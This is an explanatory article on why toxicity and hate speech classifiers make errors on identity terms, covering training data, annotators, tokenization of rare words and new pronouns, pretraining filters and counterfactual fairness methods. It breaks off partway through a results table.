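The classifier may have done poorly on Black women and gay men because it lacked examples of the particular abuse that people aim at them. Unfamiliar words are probably not the reason. The training data has well over a thousand texts each about women and Black people, and hundreds about gay people, so "black", "women" and "gay" must have appeared many times. Shah and colleagues improved accuracy on both groups without adding training data, by building a second model that estimates whether each word is hateful in its context. Accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.59 on Black women and from 0.43 to 0.57 on gay men, though it fell from 0.60 to 0.56 on Hispanic people.

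They also suggest that the classifier does worse on groups whose abuse has its own vocabulary. Word overlap correlates with accuracy at 0.41, but it also correlates with the number of training examples at 0.92, so the table can't separate the two explanations. Some of the 0.92 correlation may be an artefact, because a list of the most frequent words in only 57 texts will include many that are there by chance and are unlikely to be frequent elsewhere.

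The accuracy figures in this table are most likely the share of hateful texts that the classifier caught, because only the hateful texts in the dataset from Vidgen and colleagues have a target label. An accuracy of 0.41 would then be a false negative rate of 59%, and the table would not show how often the classifier flagged harmless texts. The figures are also noisy, because a group needed only 25 test texts to be included. A sample of that size would give every group in the table a margin of error between 14 and 20 percentage points.

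Results from newer models don't strengthen the evidence that groups with more training examples get better accuracy. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight language models on hate speech about several groups. On average, the models separated hateful from harmless texts best for LGBTQ+ people (AUC 0.69) and worst for women (0.57) and Black people (0.58), the two groups with the most texts in Shah's table. The comparison is loose because the test used different data, but the models did poorly on both groups even though the web has plenty of text about them.

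### Adding examples about one group

Shah and colleagues also trained the classifier on increasing numbers of texts about Black people, and its accuracy on that group improved. This is consistent with the weak correlation between groups, because groups can differ in the style of the abuse and the way annotators label it, as well as in the number of texts. Style and labeling stay much the same when only the number of texts about one group changes.

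In this invented example, each doubling of a group's training texts adds 4 percentage points of accuracy. Abuse of group A mostly uses open slurs, and the classifier reaches 86% accuracy with 250 texts. Abuse of group B is more veiled, so 250 texts would give only 61%. Group B has 2,000 texts, which is three more doublings, so the classifier reaches 73%. More data helps both groups, but the classifier is still 13 points less accurate on group B, which has eight times as many texts.

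Researchers can weaken the correlation further by collecting extra texts about the groups on which classifiers do badly, because those groups then end up with the highest counts.

One learning curve is weak evidence, particularly because Black people have the highest word overlap of the 15 groups. Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on more groups with machine-written text. They had eight language models write short monologues by fictional characters about 34 groups, and counted a monologue as hateful if at least four of six automated judges did. They then picked 12 groups on which a small language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, did badly without training. For each group, they trained one copy of the model on about 2,000 texts about that group and another on 67,000 texts about all 34. The table gives F1 scores in percent for five of the 12 groups and the average for all 12.

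| Target group | No training | 2,000 texts about the group | 67,000 texts about 34 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Asian people | 29.2 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Gay people | 18.6 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| Christians | 33.7 | 37.7 | 86.5 |
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
| Average of 12 groups | 28.1 | 55.6 | 79.9 |

Training on texts about a group improved the model's results on that group for all 12 groups, but the same number of texts added 48 points for immigrants and less than 3 for men. The model improved on men and Christians mainly when it also saw texts about other groups, so the number of texts about a group can be a poor measure of how much relevant training data there is. In the set of 67,000 texts, the largest group had only 1.17 times as many texts as the smallest, but F1 ranged from 67.1 for Asian people to 87.9 for immigrants.

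*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) tested a classifier that wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African American English more often than those in other dialects. Equalizing the number of training examples across dialects didn't remove the gap here either, and it stayed about the same size. Dialects aren't identity terms, but the case is similar.

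The spread in F1 may partly come from the test. The formula for the score is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of hateful texts caught, FP the number of harmless texts flagged and FN the number of hateful texts missed. If a classifier catches 80% of hateful texts and flags 10% of harmless ones for every group, its F1 is 0.84 for a group where half the texts are hateful, but 0.59 for a group where only a tenth are. Differences in wording between the texts about each group can also make scores differ. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), one language model flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points when only the identity term varied.

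Language models wrote both the training and test texts in *PersonaHate*, and these texts may not represent real posts well. Human annotators agreed with the automated labels on 87% of a sample of 400 texts, which is fairly good for this task, but they thought only 59% of the texts were written by humans.

### More data or the right targets

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether classifiers work better where researchers have labelled more data. It uses 240,000 random tweets from September 21, 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

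Performance had a correlation of −0.47 with the amount of labelled data for a language or country. This could easily be chance (p = 0.127), but it gives no sign that more data went with better performance. Performance correlated strongly, at 0.76 (p = 0.003), with how well the targets in existing datasets matched the targets of real hateful tweets.

Tonneau and colleagues measured this match by comparing the percentage of datasets that focus on each kind of target with the percentage of hateful tweets aimed at it. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of percentages are proportional and 0 when they share no targets. Suppose 60% of datasets focus on religion and 40% on gender, while 20% of hateful tweets attack people for their religion, 20% for their gender and 60% for their politics. The similarity is then only 0.42, mostly because no dataset focuses on politics.

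Real data has the same gap. Political hate was more common in tweets than in datasets for two thirds of the 12 languages and countries, and in 10 of the 12 it was overrepresented among the hateful tweets that classifiers missed. In India, where 41% of hateful tweets attacked a religious group, the datasets matched the tweets more closely and the classifiers performed much better than in the United States.

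These results may still reflect an effect of frequency, but at the level of targets. A classifier trained on few attacks on political groups could miss them even if its developers add many texts about religion. Different definitions of hate may also explain the results. Annotators for this dataset counted attacks on people's politics as hate, while many older datasets define hate by traits such as ethnicity, religion and gender. A classifier trained on an older dataset may have learned not to label political abuse as hate.

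Data from 12 languages and countries is limited evidence about identity terms, and the correlations are also unreliable for other reasons. The number of hateful tweets ranged from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India. The performance measure, average precision, summarizes what share of the highest-scoring tweets are hateful, so it tends to be higher where hate is more common. A classifier that scored tweets at random would get about 1.7% in India and 0.5% in the United States. In 10 of the 12 cases, the best classifier was Perspective API, which Jigsaw trained largely on its own labelled comments, so the size of the public datasets is a poor guide to how much training data it had.

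### Errors on single terms

Very few studies pair a term's training count with the error rate on that term. Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, drew on Dixon and colleagues' list of identity terms, but showed developers accuracy figures for groups of terms, such as "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed" together. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models*, counted identity terms in a hate speech classifier's training data, but measured its errors for broad categories such as male and female.

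In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments, rarer terms tended to have higher false positive rates. Across the ten terms compared earlier with the chart of those rates, the rank correlation between a term's count and its position by false positive rate is about −0.55. The correlation between toxic share and false positive rate is weaker, about 0.27, even though balancing the toxic shares did reduce the errors. With only ten terms, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The correlation with count may also just reflect the kind of group, since the five rarest terms all refer to sexuality or gender and the two most common are "white" and "black".

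Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, measured errors for many more terms. They used 27,665 posts from Gab that trained annotators had labelled for hate. They trained a BERT classifier 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the posts, and tested it on the rest. The false positive ratio for a term averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.03 for "Buddhist" to 1.00 for "bisexual". "Bisexual" was also near the top of Dixon's chart, which came from different data and an older kind of classifier, so its high error rate there was probably not due to chance.

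The team describes calculating the ratio by dividing the false positives by all posts with the term, whereas a false positive rate would divide them by only the harmless ones. Some ratios may be based on very few posts. "Non-binary" had only 13 predictions across the 100 runs. Each post lands in the test set in about 20 of the runs, so all 13 may come from a single post. The median term had about 800 predictions, or around 40 posts.

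The study mainly tested whether errors follow social stereotypes. Psychologists often describe stereotypes by how warm (friendly, trustworthy) and how competent (capable, intelligent) people take a group to be. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues scored each identity term on both by measuring how close its word vector was to those of 184 warmth words and 192 competence words. Terms with low scores had more false positives and false negatives. The false positive ratio was about 20% lower with a one-point increase in competence and about 8% lower with a one-point increase in warmth.

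These effects could be much smaller than they sound. "Man" has the highest competence score, at 0.22, so the gap between any two terms is probably well below one point. If the analysis used these raw scores, a difference of 0.2 in competence would correspond to a false positive ratio less than 5% lower. If it used rescaled scores, the effect would be larger.

The analysis made only limited use of term frequency. The team adjusted for the number of test posts with each term, which converts error counts into rates but doesn't show whether rare terms have higher rates. The team also controlled for frequency when it studied disagreement between annotators, and the link with stereotypes remained, but that result isn't about the classifier's errors.

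Not accounting for toxic share is a more serious gap. In the same Gab posts, annotators were more likely to label a post hateful if it mentioned a group with a low competence score. The classifier could therefore have learned to associate these terms with hate from the labels, as the one trained on Wikipedia comments learned to associate "gay" with toxicity, without stereotypes having any further effect. Word frequency may also affect the stereotype scores, because rare words have less reliable vectors than common ones.

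Classifiers can still make many errors on a group that has many training examples. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested several classifiers on machine-written texts about gay people, most of which contained the word "gay". Perspective API flagged 595 of the texts, and 508 of those were not hateful.

### Who writes and labels the texts

The style of abuse greatly affects how often classifiers make errors. Vidgen and colleagues built their dataset by asking 20 trained annotators to write texts that would fool a classifier. The annotators succeeded with 18% of the threats they wrote, 25% of the texts that dehumanized a group and 46% of those expressing subtle or implicit hostility. If the texts about women are more often subtle than those about South Asians, that difference alone could produce a gap like the one in Shah's table. Shah and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on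 texts about immigrants to a distinct style of hate speech.

Shah and colleagues describe the texts as the natural output of forum users, but this small team wrote them. In the last of the four rounds, each writer concentrated on one target group, so a low accuracy on a group may partly measure how good one person was at fooling classifiers. Writing habits did affect accuracy, since the classifier did substantially worse in an earlier round when Vidgen and colleagues tested it on writers it hadn't seen in training.

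A dataset with few writers also has less variety than its counts suggest. Hartmann and colleagues mention a well-known Twitter dataset in which one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same household give similar answers:

effective count = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of texts, m is the number per writer, and r measures how alike one writer's texts are, from 0 (no more alike than texts by different writers) to 1 (identical). A thousand texts by ten writers, 100 each, with r at 0.1, have an effective count of 1,000 / 10.9, or about 92. The formula is for estimating averages, so it's only a rough guide to what a classifier can learn. Still, it shows how a group with 300 texts by 300 people could be better represented than one with 1,000 texts by ten.

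Keyword searches distort accuracy in a different way. Because hate is rare in random posts, many teams search for slurs and other likely words and label what they find. This raises a term's count and often the share of its examples that are toxic. If the test texts come from the same search, they will contain the same keywords, and the classifier will look better than it is on the group the term refers to. Tonneau and colleagues measured an average precision of 40% on existing datasets and 9.4% on their random tweets. Much of that drop must come from the rarity of hate in random tweets, but they also found that classifiers gave high scores to tweets that were merely rude.

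Some errors on a term come from the labels. In the random tweets, classifiers more often missed hateful tweets on which the three annotators had disagreed. Opinions about a group also seem to affect how people label texts about it. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues asked 857 American adults to rate eight groups and then label 56 posts that mentioned them. For each extra point participants gave a group for competence, on an eight-point scale, they labelled about 3% more of the posts that mentioned it as hateful. The effect is small, and trained annotators had already disagreed about these posts.

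*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that labels matter apart from the number of training examples. Three pools of American raters, one African American, one LGBTQ and a control pool that was neither, labelled the same 25,500 news comments. The pools called comments toxic at similar rates, but 71% of the comments on which a pool strongly disagreed with the control raters mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of the comments with no disagreement.

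Goyal and colleagues then trained a BERT classifier on each pool's labels. Each term had the same count in all three training sets. For each term, they measured how often the classifier scored a toxic comment without the term above a harmless comment with it. The classifier trained on the control pool's labels did relatively badly on "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". The LGBTQ raters' labels improved the results for all four, though only slightly for "gay". The African American raters' labels improved the result for "muslim" but worsened the results for "gay" and "queer". They apparently trained only one classifier per pool, so some of these differences may be random variation between training runs.

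## How rare words are split and represented before classification

Rare words can cause errors that originate before a classifier is trained on labeled examples. Most current classifiers are built on a language model that converts text into numbers in three steps. A tokenizer splits the text into pieces called tokens, the model looks up a vector for each token, and the model's layers then adjust each vector based on the surrounding text. A common word is usually a single token with a well-trained vector, while a rare word is often split into several tokens.

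### Splitting words into tokens

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a list of tokens from a large corpus. BPE starts with single characters, adds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens to the list as a new token, and repeats this until the list reaches a set size. For example, suppose an invented corpus contains "he" 500 times, "her" 1,000 times, "item" 600 times and "xem" twice. The most common pair is "h" and "e", which occurs 1,500 times, so the first new token is "he". Next, "he" and "r" occur together 1,000 times and become "her". The pair "e" and "m" occurs 602 times and becomes "em", and two more merges complete "item". If the list is now full, "her" is one token, but "xem" stays split into "x" and "em" because that pair occurs only twice.

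Real tokenizers split "xem" in the same way. It is a form of "xe", one of several new pronouns that some people use instead of "he" or "she". Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models with a BPE tokenizer, and published these splits:

| Pronoun | Tokens |
|---|---|
| her | her |
| himself | him + self |
| xem | x + em |
| faer | fa + er |
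| thon | th + on |
| xirself | x + ir + self |

Pronouns aren't strictly identity terms, since they don't name a group, but BPE splits them by the same procedure as other words. The forms of "he" and "she" take 1.20 tokens on average, while the forms of nine new pronouns take 1.87.

A word's token count is only a rough guide to how common it is. "Ver", a form of the new pronoun "ve", is a single token, probably because many other words contain the same letters. The split also depends on the tokenizer. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) reports that "Nancy" is one token in BERT, but that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, splits it into "N" and "ancy".

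### How frequency affects a word's vector

Pythia's vocabulary has 50,688 tokens, about 28,000 of which are whole words or beginnings of words (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025, *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*). Each token has its own vector, which starts as random numbers and gains information from the training text only when the token appears. The vector for "her" therefore reflects many uses of that word, while the vector for "em" reflects every word that contains this token and so carries little information about "xem". The model must compute the meaning of "xem" in its later layers from the two fragments and the rest of the sentence.

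A simplified classifier shows how a poorly trained vector could cause errors. Suppose each word adds w · v to the toxicity score, where v is the word's vector and w is a list of weights that the classifier has learned. If pretraining moved the vector from its random starting point v₀ by an amount d, then

w · v = w · v₀ + w · d

The first part is noise, and the second reflects how people use the word. For a common word, d is usually large enough to outweigh the noise. For a rare word, the noise can be a sizeable share of the score, and two language models trained on the same text from different random starting points could lead to different errors on that word. Real classifiers are far more complex, and the other words in a sentence can make up for one bad vector.

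Papadimitriou and Prince tested whether word vectors in two models, Pythia and OLMo, still reflected their random starting values after training. They sorted the 1,000 most common English words into ten groups by frequency, then compared the distances between the vectors in each group before and after training. The final distances had lost all correlation with the random ones only among the 100 most common words.

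Even the thousandth most common word appears far more often than most identity terms. The traces might be stronger in rare words, but Papadimitriou and Prince didn't test any. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of frequency from that of a word's function, because many of the most common words are grammatical ones like "the" and "of". They also found that each occurrence moved a less common word's vector further than a very common word's, which partly makes up for having fewer occurrences.

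The vectors for rare words also take longer to stabilize. After about the first 15% of training, the pairs of words whose vectors moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. A model trained on too little text about a group might therefore represent the singular and plural of the group's name as less related than they are. Labelled examples of one form would then help the classifier less with the other.

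Larger models don't seem to close the gap between frequent and rare words. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compared the 2,500 most frequent words on a list from the web with the 10,000 least frequent. In two model families, increasing model size improved predictions of the frequent words more than predictions of the rare ones. Every word on the list occurs at least 10,000 times in about a trillion words, so recently coined terms may be even rarer.

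The words that appear with a term matter, as well as how often the term appears. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined facts such as Paris being the capital of France. A simple linear formula captured such a relation better in models whose pretraining data often mentioned the two terms together. Researchers could also use the quality of these representations to estimate how often a term occurred in pretraining, which may help when a developer keeps the data secret. Toxicity isn't a fact of this kind, so this is only indirect evidence about classifiers. It suggests, though, that 10,000 mentions in lists of keywords could teach a model less about a group than fewer mentions in informative sentences.

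### First names as a test case

First names are convenient for studying frequency because there are thousands of them and one can usually replace another in the same sentence. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, used 3,757 American first names and assigned each to the gender and racial group most common among people with that name. They counted how often each name appeared in reconstructions of the data used to train the language models BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet.

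White men's names were the most common in every corpus. In Wikipedia, for example, their median count was 28,455, compared with 1,566 for Black women's names. More common names were more likely to be a single token, with rank correlations from 0.63 in T5 to 0.84 in BERT. BERT's tokenizer kept 61.9% of white men's names whole but only 8.1% of Black women's. For GPT-2, the published table gives 54.1% for Black women's names and 53.5% for white men's. The 54.1% is probably a misprint, because it contradicts the paper's statement that every model kept white men's names whole most often.

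Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how much a name's vector changes with context. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "Taylor", replaced it with each of the other names, and calculated how similar each name's 1,000 vectors were to one another. The vectors of rarer names changed less, with a rank correlation between frequency and similarity of −0.52 to −0.76 across layers and models. In the BERT layer that best captured word meaning, the average similarity was 0.77 for names kept whole and 0.84 for names that were split.

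If rare identity terms behave like rare names, a classifier would get much the same vector for a term in a friendly sentence as in a hostile one, so it would have to rely more on the other words to tell the sentences apart. Splitting alone may explain some of the difference between names, because each fragment's context includes the rest of the name, which is the same in every sentence.

To measure bias, the two researchers placed each name in the sentence "This person's name is" and compared its vector v with those of pleasant and unpleasant words:

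bias score = (mean cos(v, a) − mean cos(v, b)) / s

Here a stands for the vectors of the pleasant words, b for those of the unpleasant words, and s for the standard deviation of v's similarity to all of them. A positive score means the name is closer to the pleasant words. Among non-white names in BERT, the rank correlation between frequency and this score was 0.49, so rarer names tended to be closer to the unpleasant words.

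That result depends heavily on the model and the word list, so rare names don't consistently have more negative associations. In BERT, the correlation was 0.49 with lists of 25 words but −0.02 with lists of 8. T5 showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.02 for the long lists and 0.23 for the short ones. In GPT-2 and XLNet, neither pair of lists gave a correlation above 0.02.

More text can also strengthen a stereotype, as it can in the smoothed estimate described earlier. In BERT, more common women's names tended to be more closely associated with family than with career (the correlation between frequency and association with career was −0.55). This pattern was weaker in XLNet and almost absent in GPT-2 and T5.

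The paper's claim about overfitting is no longer supported. Wolfe and Caliskan argued that the models tied rare names too closely to the few contexts where they occurred. Their evidence was that the vectors of rare names changed more between the model's lookup table and its later layers. In *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, Wolfe (2022) reported a bug in the code for this measurement and, after correcting it, found no significant correlation between a name's frequency and how much its vector changed. The erratum doesn't change the results on name counts, tokens, bias scores or similarity across sentences, but it leaves open why the vectors of rare names vary so little.

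### Separating the number of tokens from the group

Rare names, minority names and names split into several tokens overlap so much that simple correlations can't show which property matters. An and Rudinger compared 686 names, spread almost evenly across four racial and ethnic groups, two genders and different numbers of tokens. They used a BERT model trained to answer multiple-choice questions about social situations whose answers shouldn't depend on the name.

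For each name, the researchers recorded how often wrong answers containing a particular word misled the model. With "Nichelle", wrong answers containing "violent" misled it 183 times out of 5,457, or about 3.4%. This gave each name a list of 736 rates, one per word. They then tested whether these lists were enough to tell which of two groups a name belonged to, with 50% accuracy expected by chance.

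Both the number of tokens in a name and its demographic group affected how the model treated it. The lists perfectly separated Black women's names from white women's names when all of them were single tokens. The model also treated Black women's names with one token differently from those with three. The results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa were similar but weaker.

This design doesn't hold frequency constant. White women's single-token names could still be more common than Black women's, so frequency may explain some of the apparent effect of race. The test also shows only that the model treats the two groups differently, not whether it treats either group worse.

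An and Rudinger balanced the names in the labelled training data, which made the dataset about 16 times larger. This hardly helped, and they conclude that the differences come mainly from pretraining. Balancing worked better for Dixon's team, whose labelled comments were themselves skewed. Balancing seems better at correcting a skew in the labels than differences that the language model already has.

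### Giving new pronouns their own tokens

Ovalle and colleagues tested directly whether splitting a word does harm. They gave Pythia models sentences stating which pronouns a person uses, then had the models choose a pronoun for that person in the next sentence. All four models, the largest 20 times the size of the smallest, chose "xe" and its other forms correctly less than 1% of the time, compared with between 73% and 97% for "he".

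The researchers then replaced 10% of the "he" and "she" pronouns in a set of biographies with forms of "xe" and trained the smallest model on the result. One version kept the original splits, while the other gave each form of "xe" its own token with a new random vector. The table shows how often the model chose forms of "xe" correctly.

| Part of the model trained | Original splits | One token per form |
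|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 14.5% | 37.8% |
| Token vectors only | 16.8% | 53.6% |

Both versions had the same number of examples, so the splitting itself must have made the pronouns harder to learn. Training only the vectors gave the best result, perhaps because the unchanged layers already contained useful knowledge about pronouns. This training also lowered accuracy on "he" from 96.8% to 85.0%. With new tokens, replacing 50% of the pronouns instead of 10% raised the best accuracy on "xe" to 58.4%.

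Ovalle and colleagues tested the choice of pronouns, not the classification of toxic text, and trained the models on only one set of new pronouns. They also had plenty of examples, since 10% of their 462,345 biographies would be about 46,000 texts. A developer could give "genderfluid" its own token in a toxicity classifier, but its vector would start random. With only 20 labelled comments containing the word, the new token could easily work worse than the fragments.

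### Reading text without a fixed list of tokens

Some classifiers avoid fixed tokens. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a multilingual model that reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. An ordinary English letter is one byte. At each position, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes and averages the blocks' vectors, giving more weight to blocks with higher scores. It learns the scoring during training, so it can group letters to suit the task.

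Reading text as bytes helps with deliberate misspellings. A subword tokenizer may split "id1ot" into different tokens from "idiot", but only one of the five bytes differs. Lees and colleagues tested a byte model on English news comments, randomly replacing some letters with lookalikes, such as "4" for "a". With normal spelling, it did about as well as models with fixed tokens. When 10% to 50% of the letters were altered, all the models got worse, but the byte model always did best.

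The researchers then trained two of the models on comments with 30% of the letters altered. The byte model's AUC returned to its level on normal spelling, 86.0%. mT5-small, a multilingual model with fixed tokens, reached 84.5%, 2.1 points below its level on normal spelling. On hate expressed with emoji, the byte model reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for the best earlier model. The altered comments are artificial, as Lees and colleagues note, and people who try to evade moderation probably choose their misspellings more carefully.

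Reading text as bytes doesn't give a model the meaning of a newly coined word or correct skewed labels. In template tests, the byte model was no better than chance at scoring toxic sentences above harmless ones that contained the Korean or Japanese word for "homosexual". In news comments about eight identity groups, its accuracy on the worst group was 82.6%, barely higher than mT5-small's 81.8%. On veiled toxicity, a larger byte model and a larger mT5 both had an AUC of 0.607.

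On English comments from Perspective's users, a BERT model with a vocabulary made for online comments had a slightly higher AUC (0.982) than the byte models (0.977). Jigsaw launched the larger byte model in December 2021 for ten new languages and left the English classifier unchanged. Perspective's English scores from around that time therefore don't show how well a byte-level classifier works.

### How toxicity filters change term counts

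A toxicity filter can make a term rarer before a language model is trained. Suppose the filter keeps a share r of all documents and a share rₜ of those containing the term. The number of documents containing the term falls to rₜ times its old value, and their share of all documents changes by a factor of rₜ / r.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* describes filtering C4, a large collection of web pages, with Perspective API. Removing documents that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the collection, a threshold of 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. If a term appeared in 100,000 documents and only 11% of them survived the strictest filter, 11,000 would remain, and the share of documents containing the term would fall by half. The 11% is hypothetical, because the study doesn't report how many documents containing particular terms the filter removed.

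Its figures on "gay" describe text that language models generated, not the filtered web pages. The word's share of the flagged passages rose from 4.1% for a model trained on unfiltered C4 to 30.2% for one trained on the most strictly filtered version. The share for "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

The share of flagged passages that contain "gay" can be higher for the second model even if it didn't write the word more often. Suppose Perspective flags 1,000 passages from the first model, 41 of them with "gay". If the second model writes far less abuse, Perspective might flag only 130 of its passages, 39 of them with "gay". The word's share rises from 4.1% to 30%, although slightly fewer passages with it are flagged. After the researchers had applied strong measures against toxicity, human raters found that most of the highest-scoring passages were false positives.

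Filtering can also weaken classifiers built on the resulting language model. In one experiment, a small toxicity classifier trained on each model's internal representations had an F1 score of 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the most strictly filtered one. The strictest filtering also raised the language model's prediction error by 34% on the most toxic web pages, compared with 7% on the least toxic. A model trained on little abusive text may have poor representations of the words that abusers use.

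Filtering worsened predictions most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than sentences about European Americans. The test sentences came from Wikipedia, so the loss extended to ordinary descriptions of people.

Newer audits suggest that toxicity classifiers sometimes affect term counts less than other filters do. For each of four groups, Stranisci and Hardmeier measured the percentage of sentences naming people from that group that several filters removed from web pages. They use "post-colonial" to mean people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

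| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on web links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The quality filters remove text that differs too much from a chosen model of good writing. They removed far more sentences than Perspective did, and a larger share of men's names than of women's. But Stranisci and Hardmeier counted people's names, and a toxicity classifier is much more likely to react to a word like "gay" than to a name. The amount removed also depends on the threshold. In the earlier study, Perspective removed 78% of C4's documents at the strictest setting.

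The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues compared transgender and cisgender mentions in web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences with transgender mentions and 48.5% of those with cisgender mentions. The toxicity classifier used to clean OLMo's pretraining data flagged 20.5% and 23.0%, respectively, so the gap came from the word list. These percentages can't show how much either filter reduces the count of transgender terms, because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged.

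## What classifiers do with terms absent from their training data

If no labelled text contains a term, the smoothed estimate described earlier gives it the overall share of toxic texts in the dataset. A real classifier can also use the rest of the sentence, similar words from pretraining, and the fragments into which the tokenizer splits the term. These clues lead to different errors on neutral group names than on slurs.

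### What a classifier can fall back on

| Clue | Likely error on an unseen neutral term | Likely error on an unseen slur |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxic share | False positive if most training texts are toxic | Miss if most training texts are harmless |
| Surrounding words | False positive if the text quotes or discusses abuse | Miss if the rest of the text is mild |
| Similar words | False positive if the classifier reacts to related identity terms | Miss if the slur is an ordinary word with a new meaning |
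| Fragments of the word | False positive if a fragment is also an insult | Miss if the fragments look harmless |

Most comments are harmless, so a classifier trained on ordinary comments usually leaves a text unflagged unless something in it points to toxicity. With this default, the classifier correctly ignores an unfamiliar neutral term but misses an unfamiliar slur. Some hate speech datasets consist mostly of hateful texts, and a classifier trained on one of them may instead flag texts by default.

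A classifier can often use the surrounding words to judge a sentence that contains an unknown term. It can flag "I hate all [term]" whatever the term is. It has much less evidence in "Another [slur] family moved in next door", where only the slur is hostile.

Similar words and fragments can help a classifier or mislead it. Errors on "queer" may spread to "genderfluid", as they may have spread to "bisexual" in Dixon's test. With a slur like "muzrats", a tokenizer might split off "rats", which would be a useful hint. But "homoromantic", a neutral term, begins with a fragment that is also an insult.

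### Made-up words as a control

A false positive on an unfamiliar identity term could come from the unfamiliarity or from a link with toxicity. Made-up words help separate the two because they are unfamiliar but name no group. *I'm sorry to hear that* presents HolisticBias, a dataset of roughly 600 descriptors that includes eight for this purpose: "blicket", "stad", "mell", "coodle", "doff", "tannin", "fitch" and "tulver". GPT-2 assigned much lower probabilities to sentences with these words than to sentences with other kinds of descriptor.

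The made-up words are an imperfect control. "Doff" (to take off a hat), "tannin" (a substance in wine) and "fitch" (a polecat) are real English words, though people don't use them to describe each other. Also, when the researchers put the made-up words in sentences of the form "[term] are people", RoBERTa gave significantly different likelihoods for the two words in 57% of the pairs. With only one made-up word in a test, researchers could mistake the effect of its spelling for the effect of unfamiliarity.

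Made-up words can help show how much of a toxicity classifier's score for an absent term comes from unfamiliarity. In an invented example, "I am a [term] person" scores 0.05 on average with familiar neutral words such as "tall", 0.15 with made-up words and 0.55 with "genderfluid". Unfamiliarity could then explain about 0.10 of the 0.50 difference between "tall" and "genderfluid". The rest probably comes from similar words or word fragments in the training data. Researchers can also put made-up words into texts where the context makes their meaning clear, as *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) did with invented drug slang.

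Real new words can also change a classifier's output when the meaning stays the same. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested models on 341 pairs of sentences in which a new word, such as "doomscrolling", replaced another expression. The new words came from a collection gathered between 2020 and 2023. Perspective API changed its label for 2.9% of the pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o for 9.4% and Google's FLAN-T5-large for 16.0%. On average, models changed their labels most often for words built from parts of existing words, perhaps because those parts were misleading. The test had no control in which one familiar word replaced another, so some of the changes may not be due to novelty.

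### Repairs that work only for listed terms

Many methods for reducing errors on identity terms start from a list of terms. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) tested whether these methods also help with terms missing from the list. They used the 50 terms from Dixon's template test and randomly divided the 47 single-word terms into 35 training terms and 12 held-out terms. They trained convolutional networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested them on comments from another forum.

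Their measure, the counterfactual token fairness gap, is the average change in a text's score when another identity term replaces the original one:

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here f(x) is the score of text x, and x′ is a copy of the text with a different identity term. The average is over all replacements, and a dataset's gap is the average of the gaps for its texts. For example, the unrepaired classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. The score was 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.04 with "Christian" and 0.02 with "straight". If these were the only terms, the gap for the sentence with "gay" would be (0.52 + 0.70 + 0.94 + 0.96) / 4, or 0.78. A gap of 0 means that the choice of term doesn't affect the score, though the scores can still be wrong.

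Garg and colleagues tried three repairs:

- Blindness replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, so the classifier can tell that a text mentions an identity but not which one.
- Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training comments with other listed terms swapped in. Each copy keeps the original label.
- Counterfactual logit pairing penalizes the classifier during training if its output differs between a comment and a copy with another term.

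The formula for pairing is:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

The loss is the quantity that training minimizes. The function g gives the classifier's raw output, before it becomes a score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the gaps on harmless comments of at most ten words.

| Repair | Gap on the 35 training terms | Gap on held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
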